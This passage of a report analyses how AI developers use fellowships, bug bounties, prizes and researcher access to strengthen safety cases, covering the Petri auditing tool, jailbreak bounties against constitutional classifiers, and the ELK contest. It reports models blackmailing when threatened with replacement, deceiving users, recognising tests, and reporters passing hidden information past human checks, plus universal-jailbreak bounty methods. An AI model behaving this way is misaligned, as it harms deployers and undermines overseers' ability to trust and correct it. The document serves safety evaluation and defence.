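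Regular contact with a mentor matters most for unsupported inferences, because the question may change during the work. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model that fails a set of test tasks would also fail to find real vulnerabilities. A fellow might start by building harder tasks, notice that the model fails mainly because it lacks a common software tool, and want to study that instead. A mentor can approve the change in one conversation, but a grant with fixed milestones might need a new agreement.

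A fellow's project can fit a gap in a safety case only as well as the mentor understands that gap. Anthropic says that its fellows work on some of its highest-priority safety questions, but this doesn't mean that mentors take their pitches from a safety case. Fellows also choose among the pitches, so they may all pass over a measurement that is important but tedious. An organisation could avoid this by reserving a few places for named gaps and recruiting people specifically for them.

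### What the programmes offer

Anthropic began with a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people in March 2025 and now runs shorter fellowships several times a year. OpenAI announced its own pilot in April 2026. The table gives the terms Anthropic listed for its mid-2026 cohorts and those OpenAI (2026) announced.

| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
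| Pay | $3,850 a week in the US | A monthly stipend, with details on the application form |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Credits for OpenAI's public interface, and other support |
| Models | Mostly open models and public interfaces | No access to internal systems |
| Expected result | A public output, such as a paper | A substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Place | Berkeley, London, or remote within the US, UK or Canada | Berkeley or remote |

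Both companies use Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, to handle applications and provide desks. OpenAI opened its call on 6 April and planned to notify successful applicants by 25 July, and its first fellows started more than five months after the announcement. That is not much faster than the Alignment Project's first grants. Anthropic reviews applications on a rolling basis, which suits a gap found between calls.

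The two programmes have somewhat different entry criteria. Anthropic does not require a PhD or earlier work in machine learning, but candidates must be fluent in Python and already have the right to work in the US, UK or Canada. The Python requirement rules out complexity theorists who don't write code and most cognitive scientists. OpenAI invites social scientists and specialists in how people use computers, so it might take the psychologist who wants to study human judges. Both programmes favour empirical research, so work on unproved theorems depends largely on grants.

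MATS is an independent programme that pairs new researchers with mentors from several organisations. Unlike Anthropic, it does not develop frontier models, so it has no safety case of its own to complete. Its mentors can pick problems that several developers share, but a mentor from outside a company may know little about that company's unpublished argument. MATS and Anthropic's fellowship programme overlap. One of Anthropic's best-known fellowship projects came partly from MATS, and another had Owain Evans, who runs a separate non-profit, among its mentors.

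### What a fellowship costs

On Anthropic's terms, and counting four months as 17 weeks, the direct cost of one fellowship in the US is:

17 weeks × $3,850 = $65,450

4 months × $15,000 = $60,000

$65,450 + $60,000 = $125,450

That is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's average grant. The total includes a computing budget, so a fellow who needs little computing will cost less. Anthropic's weekly stipend has also risen quickly, from $2,100 in 2025 to $4,615 in a reposted listing for economics and policy fellows who start in January 2027. With the higher stipend and the same computing budget, the total would be about $138,000.

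The figure leaves out desks, the cost of interviewing applicants who didn't get a place, and employment costs. In 2025, an outside company employed the fellows, provided health insurance and a retirement plan, and presumably charged for doing so.

The largest omission is probably the mentors' time. If a mentor spends five hours a week on each fellow, a fellowship takes 85 hours of the mentor's time. For the more than 200 people who have taken part in Anthropic's programme, that would be at least 17,000 hours, or over eight years of full-time work by one person. The mentors are also the people best placed to work on the gaps themselves. A fellow works about 680 hours, eight for every hour of the mentor's, so mentoring is worthwhile if the fellow gets more done in eight hours than the mentor would in one. That seems likely for building and running experiments, but less likely for judging whether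 an inference in a safety case is sound.

### Petri, a tool for testing models

Petri, a tool for finding misbehaviour in AI models, is the clearest case of a developer using fellows' work. It addresses a shortage of data, because a model can misbehave in far more ways than people have time to test by hand. Anthropic had already spent about a year building automated auditors and had used them to assess Claude 4. Petri, which came out of the fellowship programme and MATS, made such an auditor publicly available.

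A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, such as one where an AI financial adviser learns that its owners will change its instructions tomorrow to favour risky investments for every client. An auditor model talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating the files and tools, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including self-preservation and deceiving the user.

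Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a trial on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Five models took turns as auditor, which produced 555 transcripts for each model under test. The same five models then judged every transcript, producing 2,775 scores per model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for deceiving users without prompting.

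Fellows' work on Petri has been put to unusually direct use. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The AI Security Institute also made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

It is less clear which claims in a safety case the scores can support. Anthropic warns that they are rarely useful in absolute terms, though comparisons between models are generally informative. Petri can therefore provide evidence that a new model behaves better than the last one, but a case like the debate sketch needs an upper limit on how often the model goes wrong. Researchers wrote the 111 scenarios to provoke misbehaviour, so the results don't provide such a limit for ordinary use. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations the model would face, a model that behaved well in all of them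 could still misbehave in up to about 2.7% of those situations (at 95% confidence).

Models may also behave differently because the scenarios look artificial. Anthropic's study of whistleblowing included companies that had done nothing wrong, and models still sometimes tried to report one for dumping clean water into the ocean. This suggests that they were partly responding to the story's structure. It is an undercutting defeater, because the transcripts may be accurate but not support conclusions about real behaviour.

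Later versions address some of this. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures meant to make it harder for models to notice a test. An add-on for the third version can run tests with the instructions and software from a model's real deployment. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit (not the Meridian Institute, which ran the AI Safety Fund). A fellowship lasts a few months, so a tool like Petri needs someone else to maintain it afterwards.

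### Blackmail and jailbreaks

Another group of fellows tested whether a model would act against the company deploying it. They put 16 frontier models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. The result was a rebutting defeater for any safety case that assumed a model would never do this.

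Developers have used this result too. A follow-up by Anthropic notes that later Claude system cards report substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But in the same follow-up, Anthropic used Petri to explore other simulated deployments and found more concerning behaviour. Better scores on the published scenarios therefore do not show how models behave in new ones, and a developer that relied on those scores alone would appear to have closed the gap without having done so.

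One fellow's method blocks an entire class of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) using only a handful of examples. In the boldest claim made for a fellow's work, Anthropic calls the method "a key component" of its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against people who want help making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which is public with some redactions, argues that those protections meet the company's standard, and it includes rapid response among them. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers, the models that screen conversations for dangerous content, within one to ten days. This is a real counterpart to the invented seven-day claim in the cyber template, and it needs the support of research on responding quickly.

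However, the report's description of the rapid response plan does not mention the fellow's method, so it does not show how much of the plan depends on that method. Anthropic planned to bring in its first cohort in mid-March 2025 and the report came out in May, so either the method went from a new fellow to a key safeguard in about two months, or the work began earlier. An earlier start is quite possible, because Anthropic had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the year before it launched the programme. If so, the method is good evidence for mentoring outsiders but weaker evidence for this fellowship.

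Some useful fellowship projects do not start from a known gap. In the subliminal learning project, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. Misalignment spread in the same way despite careful filtering, but only between models built on the same base model. This result is a new defeater for any safety case that relies on filtering such data. A mentor who allowed only projects from an existing list of gaps might have turned this one down.

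### How many fellows publish?

Anthropic's best-known figure for the programme is that over 80% of fellows produced papers, but the wording has changed several times. In the listing for mid-2026, Anthropic applied the figure to its "previous cohorts". Business Today (2026) widened it to include other public technical outputs. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, applied it to the first cohort only, and the wording in the reposted listing for January 2027 is "one of our earlier cohorts".

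If the figure does describe the first cohort, and that cohort had the planned 10 to 15 members, it represents only about 9 to 13 people. Anthropic's newer figure is more informative. Over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship, which would be at least 130 people. Some recent fellows may not have had time to publish, so the lower percentage does not necessarily mean that they are doing worse.

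Neither percentage measures how many gaps the fellows closed. Both count Petri the same as a paper that no developer used. A fellow who spent four months showing that a proposed safeguard would not work might publish nothing, yet save the mentor's team a year of work. The percentages also count people, not papers, so two fellows who write one paper together count as two successes. That paper would have cost about $250,000, not including the mentors' time.

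Publication is a reasonable test of whether fellows finish their work, and it lets other researchers check the results. But judging a programme by publication tends to favour projects that lead to a paper within four months. Anthropic could correct for this by asking each mentor, a year later, what the company has done differently because of the project.

### Is it mainly recruitment?

Critics could reasonably see fellowships as long job interviews. In one listing, Anthropic says that it looks for candidates interested in a full-time role at the company, and that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. Rumage gives a range of 25 to 50%. Anthropic most recently reported that over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. This may be lower than the earlier figure simply because some fellows turned down their offers. OpenAI hopes to develop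 "the next generation of talent", but its announcement doesn't mention jobs at the company.

If Anthropic wanted only recruits, each one would have cost it about $360,000 at a hiring rate of 35%, again not counting mentors' time. That price does not rule out recruitment as the main purpose, since some AI companies offer leading researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Rumage.

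Using a fellowship to recruit becomes a problem when it affects which people and projects the company chooses. A nuclear engineer who would spend four months on one gap and then return to her old job may be the best person for that gap, but she is a poor hiring prospect. Mentors may also prefer projects that let a fellow show general ability over ones that involve months of careful measurement.

Hiring a fellow is sometimes the best way to fill a gap. For example, a fellow who joins the staff can study whether a system's errors are independent, which is very hard to do from outside. Hiring also preserves what the fellow has learned. A month spent understanding the problem takes up a quarter of a four-month fellowship but only a small part of a two-year job.

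This reply works only if the recruits keep working on safety. Anthropic says the ones it counts do, but according to Rumage the programme now also has separate tracks for machine learning systems and reinforcement learning. Someone hired from those tracks might work on making models more capable. Separate hiring figures for each track would help outsiders judge how many recruits work on safety.

Most fellows do not join Anthropic, and the company says it has supported many of them in working on safety elsewhere. These former fellows may be especially useful to grant programmes because, after four months with a mentor, they know what the developer needs and can write proposals that most newcomers could not.

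## Running bounties and prizes

A bounty takes up staff time mainly at the start, when staff write the rules, and at the end, when they judge the entries, whereas a fellowship takes up a mentor's time for months. In between, contestants have little to go on except the rules, so a sponsor that writes them badly may get very good answers to the wrong question.

Anthropic has run bounties on its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for dangerous material. The bounties are a useful case because the company has published the rules, the effort involved and the results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports on the first bounty, which ran for two months in 2024.

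### The claim and the qualifying result

Sharma and colleagues reason that a non-expert who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers at almost every step. Anthropic's classifiers therefore mainly have to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. Anthropic did not claim that the model would never reveal anything dangerous, so a contestant who extracted one answer had found a weakness but had not refuted its safety claim.

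To test the claim, Anthropic gave contestants ten questions and offered up to $15,000 for a method that answered all of them. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. The 183 active contestants spent about 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all for partial successes.

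This result depends on judging each report separately, but real attackers can combine methods. Sharma and colleagues therefore pooled each contestant's reports and found that nobody had obtained fully detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions. However, contestants who shared their methods could have answered all ten at the half-detail standard, since four reports met it on the hardest question and more than 30 met it on the easiest.

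OpenAI's biology bounties partly allowed for this. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would defeat a ten-question challenge on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) then offered $25,000 for the first such prompt and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. A sponsor that pays for both can learn whether combining methods works.

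The next year, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward at $25,000 but cut the number of questions from ten to five, which could make the challenge much easier. If a method had a 60% chance of answering each question, independently of the others, it would answer all ten about 0.6% of the time and all five about 7.8% of the time. A universal method's chances would not be so uniform or independent, but the two rounds are still not the same test on different models.

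### Who enters, and for how much

Anthropic received 800 applications for its first bounty and invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, experience of attacking AI systems and ethical judgement. Fewer than half became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. A sponsor that needs 200 serious contestants would probably need to invite 400 or more.

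In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long demo open to anyone. For its next bounty, in May, it went back to invitations so that staff could give contestants timely feedback, as *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains. OpenAI also selects contestants, choosing people with experience in AI red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), security, or chemical and biological risk. Invitations keep the judging manageable, but they exclude capable people whose experience isn't evident from an application form.

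The first bounty paid about $19 an hour on average, excluding almost $3,000 that Anthropic paid for survey responses. The estimate of hours is uncertain, so the true figure could be anywhere from about $12 to $28. Although the rewards look large, this hourly rate is too low to attract most experts.

Sponsors seem to have noticed and raised their rewards. Anthropic increased its top reward from $15,000 to $25,000 in May 2025, and Claude Help Center's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists rewards of up to $35,000 in a permanent programme, with free access to the model for testing. OpenAI (2026) also made its biology bounty permanent in July and raised the reward to $50,000. Higher rewards help, but a sponsor that particularly wants a few experts to try should pay them by the day.

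The survey was worth the money because, without some record of effort, a sponsor whose prize goes unclaimed can't tell how hard contestants tried. Anthropic paid $50 for each response and told contestants that the payment did not depend on how many hours they reported. It used the answers to calibrate an estimate from its usage logs.

### Judging the entries

Anthropic received 113 reports, each answering up to ten questions. Most teams couldn't mark that many answers by hand, so Anthropic used an AI grader with a list of details to look for. According to Sharma and colleagues, contestants mainly exploited the grader rather than the classifiers, so the bounty was partly a test of its own marking scheme. Very long answers, for instance, could collect points through length alone without being very useful.

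The grader in the public demo made mistakes in the other direction. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Most contestants ran the grader again. Staff later re-marked the work of two people who had passed seven of the eight questions, which was sensible because a single grading error could have denied either of them a prize. A sponsor could limit manual checking to entries that pass or narrowly fail.

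Other disputes are about what the rules mean. Four contestants cleared all eight questions in the demo. Anthropic ruled that one had used a universal jailbreak, one was a borderline case, and the other two had not used one. It had promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a universal jailbreak, but it paid $55,000 in total, including awards to the two people who had won neither prize. The extra payments were generous and probably prevented an argument.

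The permanent programme leaves such decisions to Anthropic's sole discretion. That is convenient for the company, but contestants have to trust a judge that would rather report that nobody broke its safeguards. In the first bounty, one report initially appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had installed the classifiers and did not count it against the classifiers. This is fair if the claim is about the classifiers alone, but a safety case needs a claim about the whole system, and an attacker could exploit a failure in any part. A sponsor could name an outside adjudicator in the rules for borderline cases.

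Duplicate reports are also a problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rules reserved the main reward for the first winner, and Anthropic asks for "novel" jailbreaks in its Claude Help Center. Sponsors need a rule like this because otherwise one person could find a flaw and ten friends could report it too. But someone who spends 50 hours finding a flaw the sponsor already knows about earns nothing, and may suspect that the sponsor didn't know about it. Sponsors can reduce this suspicion by time-stamping each report and showing the later finder a redacted copy of the earlier one.

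Duplicate reports are also worth keeping and paying a little for, because a sponsor can use them to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose two groups work separately, one finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 of the flaws are the same. The second group found 40% of the first group's flaws, so a reasonable guess is that it found about 40% of all the flaws, which puts the total at 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. The groups found 14 different flaws between them, which leaves about 6 undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. For flaws, the estimate of the total is usually too low, because both groups find the easy ones.

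### Fixing the flaw and testing again

Later rounds showed that the first classifiers had a weakness because they read questions and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a replacement that reads both together, followed by two versions that use less compute. They tested each design with contestants and counted "high-risk" flaws, meaning methods that got answers to more than five of eight questions at the half-detail standard.

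| Safeguard | Queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries | Contestants' methods that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the final version were as weak as the first and flaws turned up at random, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 flaws found in those two rounds would be in the final version. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty structure between rounds. The evidence that the final version is practical to run is much stronger. It refused only 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic, whereas the prototype in the first bounty would have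 refused about 44%. Customers would not tolerate a filter that strict, so that bounty provided little evidence about how secure a usable filter would be.

The last step is to report the result in enough detail for others to judge it. Anthropic's summary, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions only one universal jailbreak against the original approach, from the demo. The technical paper by Cunningham and colleagues adds the four in the table's first row, so someone who read only the summary would get too good an impression of the original approach.

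OpenAI has disclosed less. When it announced the permanent programme, it did not say how many people had entered the earlier rounds, how long they had spent or whether anyone had won. Without those details, outsiders can't use the bounty as evidence either way. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had won and it wanted people to try harder, or because somebody had won and it was worried.

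### What it proves when nobody wins

Suppose that every attempt on a safeguard has the same chance of success, *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with no successes, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

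After 300 failed attempts, the sponsor can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. This is weaker assurance than it may sound, because if the rate were 1%, another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

The rule also doesn't specify what counts as an attempt. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries to Anthropic's final version, which implies fewer than one success in 66,000 queries. The same contestants spent about 1,736 hours, so the rule allows for as much as one success in every 580 hours. A team of four could work that many hours in less than a month. The hourly figure is more useful for a safety case because people break safeguards by searching for hours and learning as they go.

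Real attempts aren't independent, either. Contestants read the same published jailbreaks, and each tends to try many variations on a favourite idea. If 300 attempts came from ten people who each tried 30 versions of one idea, they might count as only about ten independent attempts. With *n* = 10, the exact formula gives a limit of 26% instead of 1%.

The success rate also changes over time. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days of the public demo, but four people did in the last two. If contestants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, applying the rule after the fifth day would have put the success rate below one in 880 hours, whereas the rate over the last two days was about one in 264 hours. Contestants may have learned enough by then, or the prizes, which Anthropic announced two days into the demo, may have attracted better ones.

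The biggest problem is that contestants are not a random sample of attackers. In the first bounty, Anthropic rightly chose people partly for their ethical judgement, and it paid them once the answers they extracted had half the detail of the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to push further. A determined attacker might have months, a team and automated tools. Contestants sent the two-stage version 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found several with substantial effort and automated tools.

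In some respects, attackers have a harder time than contestants. In the first bounty, Anthropic described the system's design to contestants, and a grader told them whether an answer was good enough. Someone making a weapon would have to test the answer by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo, whereas in real use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and update the classifiers. It is hard to say whether the contestants' advantages outweigh those of attackers. An unclaimed bounty therefore best supports a modest claim about effort, such as "people with these skills and this much help did not break the system in 1,700 hours".

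### Paying for something built

Some bounties pay people to build new tests rather than break safeguards. The UK institute offered one for new evaluations in 2024, and METR has offered one for tasks for testing AI agents. These bounties suit gaps where data is missing because nobody has built a way to collect it.

A test can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing, so the sponsor has to check whether the task is solvable, whether the scoring accepts every correct answer, and whether a model could score well by cheating. The first check alone can be expensive because an expert has to attempt each task. At $150 an hour, checking 50 tasks that should take eight hours each would cost $60,000. It makes sense to pay a small sum for an outline and a larger one for a finished test, so that nobody spends weeks building something the sponsor doesn't want.

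The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022–23 shows what thorough checking involves. Entrants submitted datasets of tasks on which language models got worse as they grew larger. In one task, models were told to repeat a sentence containing a spelling mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct the mistake instead. Entrants had to supply at least 300 examples, results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models and an argument for why the task mattered (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023, *Inverse Scaling*).

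The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case entrants had picked examples that GPT-3 happened to get wrong. They also paid people to answer a sample of at least 50 questions from each winning dataset, because an entrant could have produced the effect by marking correct answers as wrong. People agreed with the winners' answers at least 98% of the time.

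The Inverse Scaling Prize had two rounds, and first-round entrants could use reviewers' comments to improve their datasets and enter again. It drew 99 submissions, of which over 80 were distinct. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded neither the five second prizes of $20,000 nor the $100,000 grand prize. They wrote in *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* that they had not found the "robust, major long-term-relevant problems" they were looking for. They spent $55,000 of a $250,000 prize pool, or about $560 per submission. Entrants hoping for the advertised sums may reasonably have felt that the bar was higher than they had expected.

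Some of the winning results did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) describes tests on larger models, which Google had trained with about five times as much computing power as the contest's models. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with size at first but then recovered. McKenzie and colleagues also found a trend that reversed for the worse, on a task where models had to ignore instructions planted in their input. The contest mostly failed to find lasting problems, but it produced a useful result that nobody had listed as a goal of the prize. It showed that trends in small models may not hold in large ones, which is a defeater for any safety case that relies on such a trend.

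### Prizes for ideas

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In one example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The system may "know" that the diamond is gone, in the sense that its internal calculations represent this. ARC wanted a way to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from that knowledge. The reporter might instead learn to give whatever answer a person watching the video would believe, since this would get just as much reward on every question that people can check.

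*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), did not require a solution to the ELK problem, because nobody knew how to solve it. ARC had published a list of counterexamples, which were imaginary situations where known training methods would fail. An entrant won at least $5,000 for a method that survived all of them, so that ARC had to invent a new counterexample to break it. A promising idea that was new to ARC could win $50,000. This is a clever way to set a target for conceptual work, because it rewards measurable progress without requiring entrants to solve the whole problem.

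ARC acknowledged that the rules were not fully precise, so it offered to read rough outlines and tell people whether they were on the right track, as time allowed. If several people had a similar idea, ARC could publish a counterexample that later entrants would also have to answer. This handled some duplicates more fairly than rewarding only the first entrant, because everyone could see when the requirements had changed.

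The first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in prizes for eight of them. ARC had received 197 proposals by the end, and nobody won $50,000. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

About half of the winners proposed some version of rewarding the reporter if its answers helped another AI system with a task. Honest answers should be useful, so this might favour honesty. ARC objected that the reporter could tell people what they expected to hear while passing hidden information to the other system through details that people cannot check. Another winner proposed penalising a reporter whose answers changed a lot when the world had changed only a little. But the system's internal description of the world might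 not change smoothly with the world. If it stored facts as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" would barely change the description but would greatly change its meaning.

ARC found counterexamples like these for each of the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries. It had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised by how many people converged on them, so the prize was an expensive way to buy new ideas. The winning ideas may still be useful, though, because ARC looks for methods that work even in the worst case, and it said that such cases may or may not arise in practice. A developer might still use a method with a known but far-fetched weakness, provided its safety case listed the weakness as a defeater.

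ARC also wanted the contest to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes it as mostly a search for people ARC might hire. One winner, Hoagy Cunningham, later led work at Anthropic on the redesigned classifiers. He might have done so without the contest, but finding 32 people who could make progress on a hard problem was probably worth more to the field than their proposals were.

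### Why ideas cost so much to judge

A grader can judge an attack on a classifier by comparing an answer with a list, but judging an ELK proposal required research. Someone had to understand a new training method, work out whether an existing counterexample defeated it and, if not, try to invent one that did. The people who can do this would otherwise be working on the problem itself. ARC had two researchers at the time. If each proposal took two hours, the 197 proposals, split between them, would have taken each researcher about five weeks.

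Even then, the decisions were shaky. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) apologised for "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct its mistakes. Some proposals failed because of a counterexample that was technically new but had the same structure as an old one. ARC found it ambiguous whether these deserved a prize, so another judge could have decided either way on thousands of dollars.

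The earlier AI Alignment Prize suggests that prizes are hard to sustain. Its four successive rounds between 2017 and 2019 attracted 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists the main bottlenecks as a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time. A sponsor planning repeated rounds could ask for a one-page outline first and invite full entries only from people whose idea is new. It should also set aside the judges' time before it announces the prize money.

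## Giving outside researchers access to models

Entrants in the ELK contest did not need access to a model because they were reasoning about hypothetical ones. Most other outside work does require a model, and the kind of access needed depends on the gap being studied. A psychologist studying how judges make mistakes can work with the same access as any customer, but someone studying whether a model conceals its reasoning needs more.

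Structured access means that a developer lets selected people use a model in set ways without giving them a copy. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends it so that academics, including social scientists and ethicists, can examine models that only industry can afford to train.

### What each level of access can settle

The table runs roughly from the shallowest access to the deepest. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers often hide the trace from customers or replace it with a summary. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a particular text. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone who has them has the model.

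| Access | A safety-case question it allows | One it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Can an ordinary customer get past the safeguards? | Could the model do the harmful task if the safeguards failed? |
| Free credits | How often does the model misbehave over many thousands of tests? | Did it behave well only because it recognised a test? |
| A version without safeguards | How much can the model help an attacker when nothing blocks it? | Has training suppressed a skill that someone could restore? |
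| Fine-tuning | Can further training restore the skill or remove a safeguard? | Does the unaltered model hide the skill on purpose? |
| Full reasoning traces | Does the model write that it suspects a test? | Did the written reasoning produce the answer? |
| Activations | Can a detector find signs of deception that the text conceals? | Did training reward the deception? |
| Weights | Can an automated search find inputs that make the model misbehave? | Would the company's monitors notice? |
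| Training data or logs | Did training reward attempts to evade oversight? | What would the model do in a situation the logs do not contain? |

A researcher with only the public interface has black-box access, which means seeing only what goes into the model and what comes out. Suppose a model fails 100 hacking tasks. It may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but refuse. A filter may have blocked its answers, or the model may have recognised the test and failed on purpose. A safety case that claims the model lacks the skill must rule out the other explanations, and more tests of the same kind would not do that. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which draws on earlier papers by Casper and colleagues and by Bucknall and Trager, concludes that current interfaces lack the depth and flexibility for much research and evaluation.

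Credits let a researcher run more tests, but they don't change what each test can show. At 50 cents per test, $50,000 would pay for 100,000 tests. If the model passed them all, the researcher could be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tests was below about 3 in 100,000. The debate sketch might need an error rate of one in a billion, and testing to that standard would cost about $1.5 billion.

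Fine-tuning can distinguish between some of the explanations for a model's failure. In 2023, the ARC team that later became METR tested GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's view that it would need the final model and its own fine-tuning to judge the model's dangerous capabilities reliably. Thinking Machines explains that adversarial fine-tuning can distinguish skills a model lacks from skills that training has merely suppressed. If the model in the example solved 60 of the 100 tasks after a little extra training, it almost certainly had much of the skill already. If it solved only four, it might lack the skill, or the researcher might have trained it badly. Fine-tuning can therefore refute a claim of incapability more easily than it can support one.

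Developers can grant some fairly deep access without releasing the weights. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used a remote interface to test both the final model and a version without safeguards, and to read the model's raw reasoning. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that developers can also offer remote access to base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant. Interpretability research is harder to support this way because it often requires the weights, as *Beyond Release* (2025) notes. A developer could still run outside researchers' code on its own machines and send back the results, but the researchers would have to wait for someone at the company each time they wanted to try a new idea.

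Researchers who have a model's weights still need other kinds of access. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and controls. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests find no tendency towards it, that models never attempted it while the company was using them, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A researcher with the weights could work on the claim about tests, but checking the claim about what models did inside the company requires logs.

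The stage of development at which outside researchers get access also matters. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes access to the model from information about it and time to test it. It links all three to the European Union's code of practice, which requires companies that sign it to give evaluators adequate resources.

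Some companies already provide information as well as access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. When METR reviewed an earlier risk report by Anthropic, the company provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Claims about how staff respond to an alarm need this kind of evidence because researchers can't test them on a model.

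### Substitutes for the deployed model

Many outside researchers, including OpenAI's fellows, get much less access and often study a substitute. One substitute is an open-weight model, which a researcher can fine-tune, record activations from and remove safeguards from without asking anyone. Another is a small model deliberately trained to show a fault. One team might train it to give wrong answers about chemistry whenever a prompt mentions a certain city, then give it to a second team with a new method for detecting deception. Because the first team knows which answers are deceptive, it can count how many the method misses, which isn't possible with a deployed model whose faults are unknown.

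Either way, the result is about the substitute. To use it in a safety case, a developer needs separate evidence that the deployed model is similar in whatever respect matters. For models with a planted fault, a detector's failure supports a stronger inference than its success. A detector that misses a crude fault somebody planted in an afternoon will probably miss subtler ones too, but one that finds it may still miss a fault that developed gradually over months of ordinary training.

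Testing several substitutes helps only to a limited extent. Suppose a safeguard works on all five open models that a researcher tries. If they were a random sample, the researcher could be 95% confident only that it works on at least 55% of such models, since 0.55 to the fifth power is about 0.05. The deployed model is also not a random draw from the same population, since it may be much larger and its developer will have trained it on different data with different methods. Earlier results on whether findings carry over from one model to another are mixed. The training methods that Anthropic's agents found also worked on somewhat larger models, but subliminal learning occurred only between models built on the same base, and several trends in the Inverse Scaling Prize reversed as models grew.

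A researcher who thinks a result will carry over to the deployed model could get better evidence by predicting how that model will behave, then asking the developer to run a small test. Failing that, an older model from the same developer might be a better substitute than an open model of equal ability, because it probably shares more of the deployed model's training methods. But developers often withdraw old models, as *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* observes. A developer that wants help with its safety cases could keep a few old models available to researchers at little risk.

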